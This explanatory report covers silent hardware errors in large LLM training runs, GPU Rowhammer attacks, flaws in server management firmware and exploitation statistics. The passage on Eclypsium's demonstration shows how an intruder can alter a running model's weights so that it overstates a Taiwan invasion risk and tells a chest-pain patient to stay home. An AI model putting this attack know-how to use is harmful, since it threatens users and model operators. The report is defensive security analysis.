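Error-correcting memory catches only some of these errors. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that the most common type repairs one wrong bit and detects two, but may miss three or more. It also protects only stored data, not calculations, so if a circuit multiplies two numbers wrongly, the memory will store the wrong product.

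In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (2026), Lei, Zheng and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University traced several silent errors to particular parts of GPUs. In one GPU, all the errors came from the matrix circuits in one of its many execution units, while the ordinary arithmetic circuits in that unit calculated correctly from the same numbers. In another, one bit of a stored number changed before the GPU read it back, and the error-correcting memory reported no error.

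These errors can spread through a whole training job. In each step, the forward pass calculates the model's answers and the loss, a measure of how wrong they are. The backward pass then calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. The GPUs combine their gradients before adjusting the weights, so one GPU's wrong gradient affects every copy of the model.

Silent errors can also take far longer to diagnose than crashes. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 37 of the 678 interruptions involved silent corruption or other numerical trouble, such as results that were not valid numbers. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million.

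### Training on machines known to be faulty

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) measured the harm on real defective hardware. A cloud provider lent them 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. They used a compiler that made all healthy machines produce identical results, so any difference had to come from the faulty hardware.

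In the first experiment, the researchers compared the faulty machine's results with the correct ones after each part of the network, then replaced them with the correct ones so that errors could not build up. Three of the 15 machines made no errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the results from one part of the network were wrong. The errors often came in bursts, separated by long periods without errors.

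In the second experiment, the researchers corrected the weights only after each training step and measured the error in the gradient. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient. On the other machines, it never exceeded 4%.

Finally, they let the errors accumulate during training from scratch. The weights on the faulty machines gradually drifted away from those on the healthy ones, but the loss looked almost the same, so an operator who watched only the loss would have missed the problem on every faulty machine. One machine made no errors for 450 steps before its weights began to drift too.

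The drift was usually harmless. The researchers also fine-tuned the existing model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. The faulty machines mostly produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the machines' errors changed no more answers than shuffling the training data differently did.

The one severe failure was on a question set called CosmosQA, where the model trained on one faulty machine answered no questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for the model trained on the healthy machine. The failed model's loss had jumped near the end of training, too late to recover. Two other machines had similar jumps earlier and still produced good models. The machine behind the failure also gave normal results on two other question sets, so the damage depended heavily on the task and the timing.

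The researchers chose machines that had already failed a test, so their results do not show how common such machines are. Each model trained on a single machine, whereas in a large cluster a faulty machine would contribute only a small part of the combined gradient. This might dilute ordinary errors but would not help much against an enormous one. Close monitoring also slowed the machines down, which caused at least one to make fewer errors, so the results may understate the problem.

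### Which wrong bits matter

Faulty machines are hard to obtain and make errors at unpredictable times, so Altenbernd and colleagues used software to create errors on a healthy NVIDIA L40S GPU. The software flipped chosen bits just before the GPU multiplied matrices and restored them afterwards. The researchers trained language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights.

The models used a 16-bit number format with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent (the rough size) and seven for the finer detail. Flipping the last detail bit changes 0.5 to about 0.504, while flipping the top exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸. In the first experiment, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

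Within a training step, an error in the forward pass usually caused at most a brief jump, while an error in the backward pass could corrupt the gradient and therefore the weights. Many training programs shrink unusually large gradients, which prevented most of the serious damage. But if an error made the gradient's size infinite, the program shrank the whole gradient to zero. In a large cluster, this could waste one step's work by every GPU.

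Rare errors did much less harm than frequent ones. Without injected errors, the smallest model's loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30. It was 7.38 when the researchers injected errors in every step, 4.77 with errors in one step in ten, and still 4.30 with errors in one step in 1,000.

The researchers then developed a way to detect harmful errors. It tracks the size of the adjustments that each step makes to the weights, and flags a step if

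Δ*R* > *μ* / (*α*√Δ*G*)

Here Δ*R* is the change in the size of the adjustments since the previous step, *μ* is the average of such changes early in training, and Δ*G* is the increase in the size of the gradient. The setting *α* controls the detector's sensitivity. When the detector flags a step, the GPU recalculates it.

The test ran for 10,000 steps, with a fault about every 100 steps that lasted one to five steps. Without detection, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps on average, and the smallest model's final loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61. With detection and recalculation, its final loss returned to 3.50, and the two larger models also recovered fully. The detector slowed training by about 1% or less.

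This is close to a best case. The researchers deliberately used faults that caused large jumps, and they switched the fault off while the GPU recalculated a step, whereas a real defect might corrupt the second attempt too. They also injected faults much more often than they occur in practice, so the results are better for understanding which errors matter than for predicting how much time a real cluster would lose.

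### Silent errors in 35 million GPU-hours

Lei and colleagues looked for silent errors during ByteDance's real training jobs, some with around 10,000 GPUs. Their system, AEGIS, found 18 incidents on 13 GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. AEGIS slowed training by 0.86%.

One of its methods is a checksum, a small extra calculation that should agree with the main one. Suppose a GPU has to multiply two matrices:

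| A | B | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 5, 6 | 19, 22 |
| 3, 4 | 7, 8 | 43, 50 |

The rows of the product add up to 41 and 93. The GPU can get the same two numbers with less computation by adding up each row of B, which gives 11 and 15, and multiplying A by the result: 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. If a faulty circuit returns 54 instead of 50, the second row of the product adds up to 97 instead of 93, which reveals the error.

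In practice, rounding constantly causes small checksum mismatches. Ma and colleagues tried checksums on their faulty machines and found them unreliable. AEGIS instead calculates its checksums from the more precise numbers that the GPU holds before it rounds the final result. This makes the mismatches from rounding much smaller, and AEGIS repeats part of the calculation when a mismatch still looks suspicious.

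The other method uses work that the GPU does anyway. To save memory, training programs often discard results from the forward pass and recalculate them for the backward pass. The two versions should match bit for bit, so AEGIS compares a short fingerprint of each. This method found 12 of the 18 incidents. Checksums and related warnings found the other six, although AEGIS applied checksums to only a sample of calculations to save time.

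The team tested eight machines with known silent errors. AEGIS caught all eight, while the GPU vendor's own tests took hours and caught only two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor, because ByteDance had already used such tests to remove the more obviously faulty GPUs. But it does show that faulty GPUs can pass the vendor's tests. One GPU passed every offline test after a restart, but the same memory fault returned a month later.

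AEGIS missed at least one faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. The team found that GPU by investigating failed jobs. Other faulty GPUs may have gone undetected, so the count of 18 incidents is a minimum.

That minimum is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A 10,000-GPU job would have one about every eight days, and a 100,000-GPU job about every 19 hours. At the same rate, the 54 days of Llama 3 training would have had about 11 incidents, but Meta recorded six. Meta may have missed some, but with such small numbers the difference could also be chance.

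The rate fell during the study, from 13 incidents in the first half to five in the second, probably because ByteDance removed each faulty GPU that AEGIS identified. Operators can also use such records as a baseline. If one batch of chips has a much higher incident rate than the rest, it deserves investigation, whether the cause is poor manufacture or sabotage.

### How much a spot check can catch

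An operator without a system like AEGIS can recalculate some training steps on different chips and compare the results. Ma and colleagues recommend doing this with a spare set of machines that repeats the work of a different part of the cluster at each step.

If the operator recalculates a share *q* of the steps, and a bad chip makes a visible error in a share *e* of them, the chance of catching it within *n* steps is

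P = 1 − (1 − *q* × *e*)ⁿ

With *q* and *e* both at 1%, each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing the chip. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of catching it is 63%. Those steps take a little over two days at 20 seconds each, and the chip will have made errors in about 100 of them. Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 steps, or a week.

The chance of catching a faulty chip depends strongly on how often it errs. If it errs in only 1 step in 10,000, the chance of catching it within 10,000 steps falls to 1%. Spot checks therefore mainly find chips that err often. They are also a weak defence against a trojan, because its trigger may never occur in the steps the operator recalculates.

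The comparison works only if healthy chips always produce identical results, which ordinary training software does not guarantee. Salpekar and colleagues had to turn off several optimisations to get identical results in Meta's test for faulty servers. An operator who leaves them on must allow for small differences, and may then miss small errors.

### Software bugs that look like faulty hardware

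The same symptom can come from hardware or software. Wan and colleagues traced the causes of common problems in a month of ByteDance's larger jobs. Users' own code caused 41 of the 62 cases in which a program tried to use memory it wasn't allowed to use, but only 5 of the 26 cases in which a job froze. The researchers attributed the rest to infrastructure, which includes both hardware and supporting software.

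AEGIS once raised an alarm for hardware corruption when the cause was a software bug. The training software had read invalid input, and one of its programs then wrote data outside its assigned memory. As a result, two versions of a calculation no longer matched, just as if a chip had failed. Replacing the GPU would have removed a working chip without fixing the bug.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that was even harder to recognise. In August and September 2025, some Claude models sometimes gave worse answers, and one cause was an error in the compiler for Google's TPUs. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable candidates for the next word. For some combinations of settings, the compiled version returned completely wrong candidates.

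A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this error. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. The same prompt could then succeed once and fail the next time, depending on which operations ran before or after it and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic does not say that it suspected faulty chips, but such erratic behaviour would have been consistent with a hardware fault. The code also worked correctly on ordinary processors, which could easily have made the TPUs seem to be at fault. The company reversed the change and later switched to an exact method.

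The natural way to tell a compiler bug from a defective chip is to run the same program on other chips of the same type. The error should appear on every chip if the compiler caused it, but on only one if that chip is defective. However, a few correct runs don't rule out an intermittent fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU that they knew to be faulty, and the loss went wrong in only one run. At that rate, an engineer would need about 150 correct runs in a row to be 95% sure that a chip does not have the fault.

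## Judging attacks that cause hardware faults or enter through firmware

An attacker can deliberately cause memory errors like those that happen by accident in large clusters, and may have some choice over where they occur. Since 2025, researchers have caused such errors on NVIDIA GPUs, first to ruin a model's answers and then to take over the whole machine. Attackers can also reach AI servers without causing memory errors, through the firmware of the servers' management controllers and network cards.

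### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells lie in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row regularly. GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards, does this every 32 milliseconds. Each time a program reads a row, it slightly disturbs the charge in the neighbouring rows. Thousands of reads between two refreshes can drain a weak cell until its bit flips. On NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card, flipping a bit took at least about 12,000 reads.

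An attacker can corrupt the victim's data without permission to access it, by repeatedly reading nearby rows of memory. Researchers have studied this problem in ordinary computer memory since 2014. Manufacturers added circuits to detect rows with unusually many accesses and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around these defences.

### Why one flipped bit can ruin a model

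As with accidental errors, flips in the exponent do the most harm. Many models use a 16-bit format with five exponent bits and ten detail bits, in which the value of a typical weight is

weight = ± 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024)

where *e* is the number in the exponent bits and *f* the number in the detail bits. For a weight of 0.5, *e* is 14 (01110 in binary) and *f* is 0. Flipping the first exponent bit turns 01110 into 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

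Suppose a neuron receives the inputs 1, 2 and 1 and has the weights 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5. Its activation is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5. After the flip, the activation is 32,768. The next layer receives that number along with ordinary ones, so its results depend almost entirely on the damaged neuron, whatever the picture shows. Most weights in a typical network are smaller than 1, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it multiplies the weight by 65,536.

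In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to use Rowhammer against a discrete graphics card. They found eight weak cells in the four memory banks they tested on an A6000. The attacker's program and the victim's image classifier took turns on the same GPU. A single bit flip cut one classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, the score expected from random guessing among 1,000 categories. All five classifiers tested fell below 1%.

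Damage this severe is easy to notice, and reloading the model would repair it. With about 16 weak cells per gigabyte, the attacker could also flip only one bit in roughly 540 million, and so had to get the victim's weights onto those cells.

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on error-correcting memory (ECC). It added that the risk depends on the memory, the platform, the design and the settings (The Hacker News, 2025). ECC could repair every flip the researchers had seen, since each was a single wrong bit. But on an A6000 it slows some AI work by up to 10% and uses 6.25% of the memory, which gives owners a reason to leave it off.

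### From wrong answers to control of the machine

In April 2026 three attacks went much further by corrupting the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is and which parts of the memory the program may use. If an entry points a program to page 12 (01100 in binary), one flipped bit can make it point to page 28 (11100), which may belong to someone else. If that page holds part of the page tables, the program can rewrite its own permissions and reach all of the GPU's memory.

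The GPU can also read and write the host's memory directly. A unit called the IOMMU can limit which parts of that memory each device can access. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, take over the host only if the IOMMU is off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that this is the default in BIOS settings. GeForge flipped 1,171 bits on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, and 202 on an A6000. In the RTX 3060 demonstration, it gained full administrator rights on the host.

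The third attack works even with the IOMMU on. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used the GPU to corrupt data that NVIDIA's driver trusts, then exploited bugs in the driver to take over the host. The hardware flaw gets the attacker as far as the driver, but the last step is partly a software attack because an update can fix those bugs.

GPUBreach also makes Rowhammer much more relevant to model theft. The researchers read a language model's weights from GPU memory, as well as another program's secret encryption keys. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's mathematics library, which cut the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero. The weights stayed intact, so checking them would not have revealed the attack. An attacker would also not have to find a critical weight in each model, because many models use the same library.

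All three attacks relied on ECC being off. That was realistic, since Lin and colleagues found two cloud companies that rented out vulnerable cards with ECC off by default. Many consumer cards don't have ECC at all, and BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* reports that the researchers know of no protection for those cards. NVIDIA told the researchers it might update its July 2025 notice. Google paid them a $600 reward, which suggests it did not think its own systems were in much danger.

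### GPUThor and error correction

In August 2026, most of the same team showed that ECC was not enough. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to disturb the memory much more intensely. The table compares the five attacks, with flip rates the researchers measured on an A6000 with ECC off.

| Attack | Published | Cards on which it flipped bits | Flips per gigabyte (A6000) | Most serious result |
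|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | July 2025 | A6000 | 16 | Ruined image classifiers |
| GeForge | April 2026 | RTX 3060, A6000 | 18 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | April 2026 | A6000 | 45 | Control of the host, IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | April 2026 | RTX 3060, A6000 | 758 | Control of the host, IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | August 2026 | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 114,488 | Control of the host, ECC on |

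The figures for the older attacks are the ones Lin and colleagues cite. They give 94.8 flips per memory bank for GDDRHammer, while TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* gives 129. The difference is small compared with GPUThor's 14,311.

GPUThor's headline figure of up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as GPUHammer is somewhat misleading, because it compares GPUThor on an A5000 with GPUHammer on an A6000. The A5000 was the most vulnerable card in the study, with about 377,000 flips per gigabyte. On the A6000 alone, GPUThor caused about 7,000 times as many flips as GPUHammer and 150 times as many as GDDRHammer.

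Many flips can defeat ECC because several may fall in the same small block of data. For example, suppose a memory stores every bit as four copies, so that 0 becomes 0000. If one copy flips, the memory reads 0001 and can restore 0000. If two flip, it reads 0011 and detects an error, but can't determine whether the original bit was 0 or 1. If three flip, it reads 0111, treats the remaining 0 as the error and changes the block to 1111, so it reports a successful repair even though the data is now wrong.

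NVIDIA's ECC uses much less extra data than this. Its design has not been published, but the researchers infer that it adds one byte for every 16 bytes of data. With ECC off, they found 387 16-byte blocks with two flipped bits and two blocks with three across the four cards. When they turned ECC on and tested four memory banks of an A6000, the card detected 94 errors that it could not repair. It also mistook one three-bit error for a single-bit error and changed a fourth bit in trying to repair it.

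The detected errors are useful to anyone who wants to stop the machine. On these cards, one such error ends every program on the GPU and forces a reset. The researchers caused about one an hour. (Some press reports say one every two hours.) If the reset takes 0.3 hours, then

share of time lost = 0.3 / (1.02 + 0.3) ≈ 23%

which is about five and a half hours a day. Each error also uses up some of the card's spare memory rows. Within 18 hours the A6000 had marked itself as defective, and the researchers point out that a dishonest owner could use this to claim a free replacement.

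Both kinds of error let the researchers take over the host. The triple error worked even with the IOMMU on, because the card did not detect it. The double errors worked only with the IOMMU off. The GPU detected them but kept running for about 10 milliseconds, and the takeover took less than one millisecond.

This is good evidence that ECC does not make an A6000 safe, but it comes from one card, and the version of the attack that also defeats the IOMMU depended on a single triple error. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly says that the team took over hosts with ECC on for all four models. The other three cards belonged to a cloud provider that did not let customers turn ECC on, so those customers could not have followed NVIDIA's 2025 advice.

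NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026, and OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, summarises it for its members. The advice is to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review which users share a GPU, and choose data-centre products where security matters more. NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or greatly limit the takeover of the host. That claim fits the double errors better than the triple one. OSG also warns that a driver update alone cannot fully solve the problem. The researchers think a proper solution needs stronger error correction or better defences inside the memory, so owners of existing cards can only reduce the risk.

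### Whether data-centre accelerators are vulnerable

Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a Rowhammer attack on an accelerator with stacked memory, the kind of accelerator that large AI models normally run on. Lin and colleagues found no bit flips on an A100 in 2025, and the GPUThor team found none on an A30 in 2026. Both GPUs have stacked memory. According to CyberInsider (2026), NVIDIA also says that the GPUThor patterns caused no flips in any tests it knows of on devices with HBM2e, a type of stacked memory.

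Several cards with ordinary graphics memory also resisted GPUThor, including the A10, the L4, the L40 and the RTX 4090. The danger therefore depends on the particular memory and its defences, so "GDDR6" on a specification sheet does not show whether a card is vulnerable.

These negative results are fairly weak evidence of safety. The GPUThor team tested only one gigabyte of memory on each of the additional cards, using patterns it had developed for the vulnerable ones. The A6000 is also a good reason for caution, since improvements to the attack raised its measured flip rate 7,000-fold in 13 months. Stacking doesn't make memory immune, because researchers flipped bits in a stacked memory chip on a laboratory test board in 2023. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice suggests that the Hopper and Blackwell generations, which include its main data-centre accelerators, may be affected.

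Newer stacked memory, such as the H100's, has additional error correction inside the memory chips. This probably hides single bit flips, but several at once could still get through. Data-centre GPUs since the A100 can also often limit a detected error to the program that caused it, which makes it harder for an attacker to stop other users' work.

The GPUThor paper says the A100's error correction has the same weakness, so a triple error there could also go undetected. An attacker would first have to cause a triple error, and nobody has yet reported even a single bit flip on an A100. Some press coverage went further than the paper and suggested that GPUThor could take over a server with an A100.

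### What an attacker still needs

Sceptics object that Rowhammer works only if a long list of conditions holds. The attacker must know the exact hardware and software, and which bits to flip. The target must run the attacker's code for minutes or even days. It must not repair its memory quickly enough to undo the flips, or compare its results with those of other machines. It must also not crash, as running systems usually do when somebody flips bits in them. The sceptics argue that researchers are studying conditions that rarely occur together, and that attackers will keep using simpler methods, such as getting somebody to run a malicious program.

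The argument was persuasive for GPUs in 2024, when nobody had shown that Rowhammer worked on their memory. Results since then have weakened some of the conditions, but not all.

An attacker still needs to know the hardware, because a method that works on an A6000 fails on an A10. This is easy in a cloud, where customers choose the type of card they rent. The attacker also knows much of the software, since most AI programs on NVIDIA GPUs use the same driver and libraries, and NVIDIA publishes part of the driver's source code. The attacker no longer has to know the victim's model in advance, because GPUBreach gives access to all the memory, where the attacker can look for the model. GPUThor also removed the need to know the error-correcting code beforehand. NVIDIA keeps that code secret, but the researchers learned enough about it by watching how the card behaved.

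With ECC off, taking over a host with an A6000 took 21.9 hours using GPUHammer's method, nearly all of it spent searching for suitable weak cells. GPUThor took 1.1 minutes. With ECC on, the preparation still takes about four days, and the attack itself takes less than two minutes. Weak cells differ from card to card, so the attacker has to prepare on the same card it will later attack. A cloud company could interrupt the preparation if it moves customers between machines or notices thousands of corrected errors, though Lin and colleagues found that the card's error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand.

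Attackers can now avoid crashing the GPU more easily, but crashes are still a problem for them when ECC is on. Only one of the 95 multi-bit errors left the GPU running. An attacker who used one of the others would have taken over the host, but the operator would also see a GPU failure in the log. Such failures are common enough in a large cluster that the operator might not suspect an attack. An attacker trying to interrupt a competitor's work would want the GPU to crash.

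Redundancy would still stop many of these attacks. If three machines ran the same model and the system used the majority answer, a bit flip in one machine would not change the result. But this would triple computing costs, so AI companies are unlikely to do it for ordinary requests. It also would not prevent theft, because an attacker needs to read the weights from only one machine.

The requirement that the target run the attacker's code has barely loosened. All five GPU attacks start with a program that is already running on the card. An attacker can easily meet this requirement when a company rents GPUs to strangers. The Next Web argues that GPUs used for AI often run untrusted code even when nobody shares them, since developers download models and software packages and give AI agents places to run programs. That is a fair point, but it applies to these attacks only if the untrusted code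 can use the GPU. Someone who sends questions to a chatbot cannot normally choose which rows of memory the GPU reads.

Companies that let strangers run programs on vulnerable cards should therefore take Rowhammer seriously. For a company that runs only its own software on accelerators with stacked memory, the sceptical argument still holds up well. No criminal use of Rowhammer on GPUs is known, and Sims noted in April 2026, in *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs*, that nobody had reported a Rowhammer attack outside research. That was before GPUThor, whose code was scheduled for release on 15 November 2026. Public code makes an attack easier to repeat, so the earlier lack of reported attacks may be a poor guide to the next few years.

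### Management controllers under attack

The evidence about firmware is different because attackers have already used firmware in attacks. Many server manufacturers use MegaRAC, management-controller firmware from American Megatrends (AMI).

In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC that lets an attacker bypass the login remotely. On 25 June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. It was reportedly the first flaw in a management controller on that list (Cyber Security News, 2026).

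The listing is stronger evidence of real danger than any of the Rowhammer experiments, because CISA lists a flaw only if there is evidence that someone has used it. But the listing does not show how many servers the attackers reached, or whether any of those servers ran AI models. That this is the first such flaw on the list could mean that these attacks are rare, or that owners seldom notice them because ordinary security software runs on the host and cannot see inside the controller.

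On the company's own initiative, NVIDIA's security researchers examined controller firmware from AMI that is common in data centres. Working from a copy of the finished firmware, without its source code, they found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits.

Several of the weaknesses were basic. The firmware encrypted users' passwords but stored the keys beside them. One flaw allowed an attacker to run code on the controller without logging in. The firmware also lacked protections that make such flaws harder to exploit, such as loading programs at unpredictable places in memory. Ordinary operating systems have had these protections for many years.

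The team also used the controller's remote keyboard and screen to change how the server started, which gave it access to the operating system without a password. Secure Boot, which checks the software that a machine loads at start-up, was already off on that server, but the team confirmed that it could have turned Secure Boot off through the controller. The disk was unencrypted, so the team could read its contents, which on an AI server could include the model's weights.

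NVIDIA reported the flaws to AMI, which prepared fixes for its customers. The study is credible partly because the results were embarrassing for NVIDIA, whose DGX H100 servers rely on such controllers. It doesn't measure how many servers are open to attack. Attackers could exploit some of the flaws only after logging in, and for all of them they would need a way to reach the controller. NVIDIA advises owners to keep controllers on a separate network and never to connect them to the internet.

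One flaw in common firmware can affect servers from many manufacturers, and an exploit that works on one will often work on the others. Rowhammer is less convenient for an attacker because even two cards of the same model have different weak cells.

### Eclypsium's altered chatbot

In October 2026 Eclypsium showed that an intruder who had reached this part of a server could change an AI model's weights while the model was running on an NVIDIA platform. After the change, the model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, and in another test it told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. According to a CNN report carried by Scripps News, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

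An attacker who can freely read and write a model's memory can make many small, coordinated changes while the model still answers most questions normally. This is harder to notice, and in that respect more worrying, than a randomly flipped exponent bit, which usually makes the model useless, so the operator soon finds out.

To carry out the attack, an intruder generally needs to be on a network that can reach either the management controller or a data processing unit (DPU), a programmable network card with its own processor. Some security settings also have to be off. The DPU can then read and change the machine's memory directly, as a GPU can when no IOMMU restricts its access. The attack does not require a defective chip, so under the definitions used here it is a software attack, although the press described it as hacking hardware.

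Eclypsium sells products that look for firmware and supply-chain risks in AI infrastructure, so frightening demonstrations are good advertising for it. However, Eclypsium (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups, and it says the two companies have worked together on protections against these attacks, so it is not simply a critic of NVIDIA.

NVIDIA said it had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry, and added that strong memory protections can block the attack. Calling the scenarios hypothetical is a little unfair, since Eclypsium had carried them out. But the rest of the reply fits what the researchers said, because they agreed that protections exist and that their effect depends on how operators configure them.

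CNN also asked two independent hardware security experts to review the findings, and both considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as others that use direct access to memory, which makes the demonstration more believable but less novel. The main uncertainty, which the experiment was not designed to measure, is how many AI servers have the necessary settings off and a controller or DPU within an intruder's reach. Intruders have at least some ways in, since the security researcher HD Moore disclosed several more controller vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026.

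### Where these attacks begin

The attacks differ greatly in how they work, but in each case the attacker first needs some kind of access to the system.

| Attack | Access at the start | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A program on a GPU shared with the victim | Damage to the victim's model |
| GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach, GPUThor | A program on the GPU | Control of the whole server |
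| CVE-2024-54085 | A connection to the management controller | Control of the controller |
| NVIDIA's controller study | A connection to the controller, sometimes also a login | Control of the controller and the server |
| Eclypsium's demonstration | A connection to a controller or DPU, with some protections off | Altered answers from the model |

An attacker can get the access in the middle column legitimately by renting a GPU. Otherwise, attackers usually get it through a stolen password, a software bug, a malicious package or a badly configured network. None of these attacks requires anyone to visit the data centre or tamper with a chip in a factory.

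The value of a hardware fault to an attacker depends on what the attacker can already do. An intruder with administrator rights on the host can copy the weights directly and would gain little from Rowhammer. A customer who rents part of a GPU has no such rights, so a flipped bit could be the only way to reach another customer's model. The same flaw can therefore be serious for a cloud company but minor for a laboratory that owns its machines and trusts everyone who uses them.

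The software has to be trustworthy as well as the people. If a researcher at that laboratory installs a malicious package, the attacker who wrote it can run programs on the GPU without having an account there. On a vulnerable card, the attacker could then use Rowhammer to turn the researcher's limited access into control of the server. But the attacker wouldn't need Rowhammer to steal any weights the researcher is allowed to read.

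## Measuring software attacks on the same machines

Attackers without a legitimate account usually need a software flaw or a stolen password before they can try Rowhammer or tamper with firmware. Public data is much better for software attacks than for hardware attacks. An operator can use it to estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed, as a baseline, although the published figures measure very different things.

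### Published flaws and exploited flaws

A publicly recorded security flaw normally gets a standard identifier called a CVE number. More than 100,000 flaws received one between January and mid-November 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). The figures come from the security company VulnCheck, which says attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws.

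| Measure | 2026 figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | More than 100,000 by mid-November | Flaws nobody has reported, bad settings, stolen passwords |
| Flaws added to VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws | 1,363 by mid-November | Attacks nobody noticed |
| Flaws added to the catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | 324 by 27 November | Also flaws without a workable remedy or relevance to the US government |
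| Flaws that attackers tried on VulnCheck's decoy servers | 694 from January to November | Attacks aimed at one chosen victim |
| Successful break-ins | No complete count | |

The 1.4% seems to be VulnCheck's 1,363 catalogue additions divided by the number of flaws published this year, but some of those additions are older flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that 71% of this year's additions to CISA's catalogue had 2026 CVE numbers. If VulnCheck's catalogue has a similar mix, attackers have so far exploited about 970 of this year's flaws, or roughly 1%. That share will rise, because attackers have had little time to exploit the flaws published in autumn.

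Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploited flaws, deliberately omits the percentage of published flaws that are exploited. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of published flaws without making anyone less safe. The percentage could therefore fall even if the number of exploited flaws did not.

The number of exploited flaws matters more to an operator than the percentage. If the percentage stays at 1.4% while the number of published flaws doubles, the operator has twice as many urgent repairs to make. CISA added 324 entries to its catalogue up to 27 November, compared with 224 in the same period of 2025. From August, it added 152 entries, compared with 72 a year earlier, which accounts for 80 of the 100 extra entries.

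### From a flaw to a break-in

An entry in a catalogue shows that somebody used a flaw somewhere. To estimate the chance of a break-in at one organisation, an operator can count the exploited flaws that affect its own software in a year, *n*, and then estimate two probabilities for each. The first, *r*, is the chance that an attacker can reach the vulnerable program. The second, *u*, is the chance that someone who can reach it attacks successfully before the operator repairs it. Then

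P(break-in) = 1 − (1 − *r* × *u*)ⁿ

In an invented example, 20 exploited flaws a year affect a company's software, attackers can reach 1 in 10 of the vulnerable programs, and they have a 1 in 20 chance (*u*) of getting in before the repair. The chance of a break-in during the year is then 9.5%. Halving *u* by installing updates faster reduces it to 4.9%. If an intruder has a 1 in 20 chance of getting from the first machine to the model's weights, the yearly chance of theft is about 0.5% without the faster updates. The formula treats the flaws as independent, although a company that is slow to repair one is probably slow to repair others.

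Many exploited flaws do not let an attacker in from outside. In *KEVology*, Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, found that only 483 of the catalogue's 1,488 entries in January 2026, or 32%, gave an attacker immediate access. Beardsley counted flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network, without a login or any action by the victim, to make serious changes to the system. The rest often help an intruder who is already inside.

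The 32% figure is probably too low for an operator worried about theft, because the last condition excludes flaws that reveal secrets but change nothing. One example is a 2025 flaw in the MongoDB database that let strangers read parts of its memory without logging in. A password in that memory could be enough for an attacker to carry out a theft.

Operators also have less time to make repairs. VulnCheck found that the median delay between a flaw's publication and its appearance in the company's catalogue fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*. An operator who installs every update within a month would still be too late for many flaws, because attacks on 23% of the flaws exploited in the first half of the year had begun by the day of publication.

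Decoy servers show how quickly opportunistic attackers react. VulnCheck set up decoys running OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, after more than 100 flaws in it became public in November 2026. In 23 days, the decoys recorded over 1,000 attacks, which exploited eight flaws. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) points out that none of the eight was in CISA's catalogue, so the catalogue is far from complete. But the attacks came from only 12 internet addresses, and decoys are deliberately easy to break into, so the count does not imply a similar number of break-ins at clinics.

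### Break-ins without a flaw

In Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report*, intruders got in through stolen login details in 22% of breaches and through software flaws in 20%. A baseline built only from software flaws would miss the breaches that began with stolen login details, because an intruder who can log in doesn't need to exploit a flaw.

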